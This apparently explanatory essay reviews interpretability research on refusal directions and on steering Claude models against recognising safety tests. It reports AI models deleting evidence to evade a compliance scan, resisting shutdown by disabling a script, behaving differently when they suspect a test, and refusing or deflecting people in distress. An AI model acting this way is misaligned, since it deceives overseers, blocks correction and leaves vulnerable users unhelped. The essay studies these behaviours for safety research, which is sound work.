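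Removing the direction confirmed that it contributed to these refusals. On Reddit posts chosen to include many that the model had refused, Llama's refusal rate fell from 34.0% to 0.3%, counting replies that deflected without explicitly refusing. In Phi-4-mini, explicit refusals fell from 19.7% to 0.5%, but other kinds of non-engagement rose from 15.6% to 18.1%. The direction therefore explains Phi's explicit refusals much better than its tendency to avoid the subject.

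The replies did not improve. In Llama, the share with at least one flagged problem rose from 48.2% to 71.9%, and the share that named the risk of suicide or self-harm fell from 73.7% to 52.6%. Across two models and three datasets, flagged problems became more common in five of six comparisons and stayed level in the sixth. Some of the increase may be because a reply that engages with someone gives a judge more to criticise than a brief refusal does, but that wouldn't explain why fewer replies named the risk.

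Telling the models that a post expressed suicidal thoughts made them refuse less without making their replies safer. When Gemma-3-27B received such labels with posts from X, the share of replies that were inattentive to the person fell from 11.9% to 6.2%, but the share containing inaccurate information rose from 13.6% to 63.2%. Inaccuracies in replies to labelled posts included unreliable or irrelevant support resources.

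A protocol written with clinicians worked much better. It told the model to acknowledge what the person had said, check their immediate safety and help them find support. Given alone, it significantly reduced flagged problems in 22 of 24 comparisons. Goel and colleagues then measured how far their instructions moved activations along the refusal direction, and added or removed only that shift. These are the results for Phi-4-mini on the Reddit posts, where the instructions combined the protocol with labels:

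| Condition | Did not engage | At least one flagged problem |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 35.3% | 44.7% |
| Original prompt, refusal direction removed | 18.6% | 71.4% |
| Original prompt, refusal signal lowered by the measured shift | 15.2% | 57.4% |
| Protocol and labels | 1.7% | 2.9% |
| Protocol and labels, refusal signal restored | 10.5% | 3.7% |

Restoring the refusal signal brought back some refusals but hardly any problems, which suggests that the instructions did not improve replies mainly by weakening that signal. In Llama, even the effect on refusal was not specific to the direction, because random shifts of the same size reduced refusals about as much.

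The quality scores come from a language model, so they don't show whether a person in distress would feel supported or seek help. The result is still clear enough to show a limit of the refusal account. The direction predicts many of these refusals, and removing it prevents most of them, but neither fact shows how to produce a good reply.

### Steering against the recognition of tests

Developers also use partial accounts of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, to check whether their own safety tests are misleading. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, released with the model in 2025, describes 100 invented scenarios that tempt the model to misbehave. In one, a compliance scan may expose the model's misconduct, and the model can delete the evidence without leaving a record. The earlier Claude Sonnet 4 took a misaligned action in about 11% of the scenarios.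 Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in none, but in over 80% it wrote that the situation looked like a test.

Anthropic's researchers wanted to find out whether recognising the test had improved the model's score, so they assembled 14 vectors that might represent that recognition. Ten were sparse autoencoder latents, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". The other four came from pairs of prompts in which one prompt described a scenario as fictional and the other described it as real. They then steered the model away from each vector at every token.

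Every vector made the model mention tests less often. Most produced misaligned actions in 1% to 5% of scenarios or in none, and the highest rates were 8% to 9%. Steering against ten random latents produced no misaligned actions, so they weren't just an effect of disturbing the model strongly.

The figure of about 8%, sometimes cited as the rate of misalignment that the tests had hidden, comes from the most effective vectors. It is also imprecise, because eight misaligned actions in only 100 scenarios are compatible with an underlying rate of roughly 4% to 15%. The result also varied between tests, with misaligned actions rising from zero to a few percent in scenarios about sabotaging research but staying at zero in scenarios about financial crime.

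Recognising tests does not account for all of the model's improvement either. Under the same steering, an earlier training snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more than the final model, and in some cases more often than Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic concluded that later training had made the model more aware of tests and had also improved its behaviour in ways that did not depend on that awareness.

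### What the vector left unknown

The experiment showed that good behaviour in these tests depended partly on something the vectors affected. It didn't show what the model would do in real use, because steering changes the model as well as its apparent belief about the situation. In the scenario with the compliance scan, the steered model deleted the files without reasoning about it, which was unusual for misaligned actions by an unsteered model. Anthropic suggested that steering might have made it carry out every available action without much thought, or impaired its reasoning.

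A vector could also represent both the recognition of tests and something else, such as ethical behaviour. Subtracting it would then directly make the model less ethical. Comparisons with random vectors cannot rule this out, since those vectors presumably contain little of either. Anthropic thought it unlikely because neither the contrasting prompts nor the latents' labels referred to good or bad conduct. A vector can also capture a prompt's format. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* cites a 2026 study by Viliana Devbunova, which found that classifiers trained to separate benchmark prompts from ordinary chat mainly tracked the prompts' layout.

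The latents' ordinary activity only weakly supported the explanation. Anthropic ran the earlier snapshot ten times on each scenario and looked at four of the latents. When the model didn't mention being tested, their activity was only slightly better than chance at predicting whether it would misbehave. This resembles the evidence on unknown names in Gemma, where strong steering had a large effect but normal differences in the latents explained little.

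Some people describe the model as deliberately choosing the ethical option to pass the test. Anthropic found no evidence of this and suggested that recognising a test might remind the model of its principles. The steering results fit both explanations, but the difference matters because a model that deliberately performs for its evaluators might pursue other goals when it thinks nobody is watching, while a model that needs reminding might just be careless.

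Researchers can check whether steering against evaluation awareness works by applying it to a model whose behaviour outside tests they already know. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes a project that trained models to act differently in evaluations. If steering makes such a model behave in tests as it does outside them, researchers have better reason to trust the method on a model whose behaviour outside tests they don't know.

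### Later uses of the method

In April 2026, Anthropic reported a similar experiment on an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Its researchers steered against three vectors representing awareness of tests, sensitivity to monitoring, and behaving differently when observed. They also improved the control by replacing random latents with pairs of sentences unrelated to safety, such as one about a train arriving and one about a train leaving.

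Misaligned behaviour rose moderately, mainly because the model cooperated more with people who wanted to misuse it. The effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation were limited. In Claude Opus 4.7, the same three vectors affected deception and important omissions slightly more than in earlier models, though Anthropic still called the effect modest.

These experiments had to use weak steering to avoid garbled or otherwise odd output. Anthropic set the strength for Mythos Preview at about the highest level that rarely produced such output. A small effect could therefore mean that the model's recognition of tests has little influence on its behaviour, or that the steering removed only part of that recognition.

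It is also difficult to measure how often a model recognises a test without mentioning it. Anthropic compared two methods, a vector similar to those used for steering and a tool that summarises activations in words. They agreed only weakly, and Anthropic described the vector as noisy. Based on the tool's summaries and the model's own text, 7.6% of the model's turns in a filtered set of automated safety tests showed evaluation awareness, and most of these never mentioned it. Another 9.4% were ambiguous. Only seven of about 2,700 turns from real coding work inside the company showed signs of evaluation awareness.

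In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5, a later model, also had significant rates of evaluation awareness and did not always put it into words. Researchers therefore can't rely on the model's text to identify which test results to discount.

### Should a useful result be enough?

Supporters of "pragmatic interpretability" regard the Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit as a success. Google DeepMind's interpretability team adopted this approach in December 2025, when it gave up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team argued that the field's useful results had come from very incomplete understanding, and that researchers should judge their work by proxy tasks, which are measurable problems that stand in for the real goal. One example is getting a model to reveal an objective that someone has secretly trained into it.

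The team's argument drew on its own experience with sparse autoencoders. For much of 2024, it had measured progress by how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed activations, but it could not tell how a given error affected their usefulness. It learned more by testing the prediction that classifiers built from latents would work better on unfamiliar data. That prediction was mostly false. In the Claude audit, too, simple contrasts between prompts worked about as well as latents, despite the field's efforts to find better directions.

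Some problems can be solved without looking inside the network. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the prompt stated clearly that shutdown came first, the model always complied. Other researchers later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction. The explanation was enough to change Gemini's behaviour, but it did not cover every model that resisted shutdown.

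Critics worry that researchers who look for quick, measurable results will neglect the open-ended work that leads to major discoveries. One critic points out that Newton and Darwin could hardly have planned their work around its eventual uses. Researchers can also get good scores without understanding the model. The DeepMind team acknowledged this risk, giving the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions and so might do very well on a benchmark but miss a model that deceives strategically. The team replied that a proxy task can itself test understanding, for example by requiring researchers to predict the effect of an intervention before they try it.

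The study of suicidal thoughts supports both sides. If the task had been to make Llama refuse fewer people in distress, removing the refusal direction would have looked like a near-complete success. But the replies had become worse, which only a separate measurement of their quality showed. That measurement is also a task score, so the critics' objection applies more to badly chosen tasks than to judging work by tasks. The objection is stronger when nobody can measure the outcome that matters, as is usually the case when developers want to know how a model will behave in untested circumstances.

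### Predicting, changing and ruling out

Different uses of an explanation need different amounts of mechanistic detail, and part of the dispute comes from overlooking this. Predicting behaviour in familiar cases needs the least. If a component reliably correlates with refusal, someone can use it to predict which posts Llama will refuse without knowing how it arises or whether it causes anything. But they have to check the prediction again when the inputs change, because the correlation may depend on a part of the mechanism that the account omits.

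To change a behaviour, an intervention must act on something that causes it. This needn't be the only cause, or even one that normally matters much, as long as the intervention works and its side effects are acceptable. Knowing more of the mechanism may help predict those side effects, but it doesn't guarantee better control. In the study by Goel and colleagues, the clinicians' protocol worked far better than removing the refusal direction, although nobody knows in detail how the protocol changes the computation.

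Ruling a behaviour out is much harder, because the account has to cover every route to it or bound the effect of the parts it omits. Proofs about small transformers provide such bounds, but nobody has produced one for a large chat model. Tests are a weak substitute when the behaviour is rare. Developers would need about 30,000 random tests for a 95% chance of catching misbehaviour that occurs in one of every 10,000 situations, and the model would have to behave the same way in tests as in real use.

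Steering can reveal that a model is capable of behaviour that ordinary tests missed, but it cannot rule out further behaviour of that kind. The absence of misaligned actions in the financial-crime scenarios shows only that the vectors tested did not produce any at the strengths used. Anthropic acknowledged a similar limit in its audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, writing that even a perfect understanding of how a model behaves in contrived tests would probably not give enough confidence about its behaviour in the real world.

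Developers still have to decide whether to release a model, so they estimate the risks they cannot rule out. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the company found no long-term strategic deception when it monitored the model's use inside the company. But it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, from "very low" to "low", because recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain.
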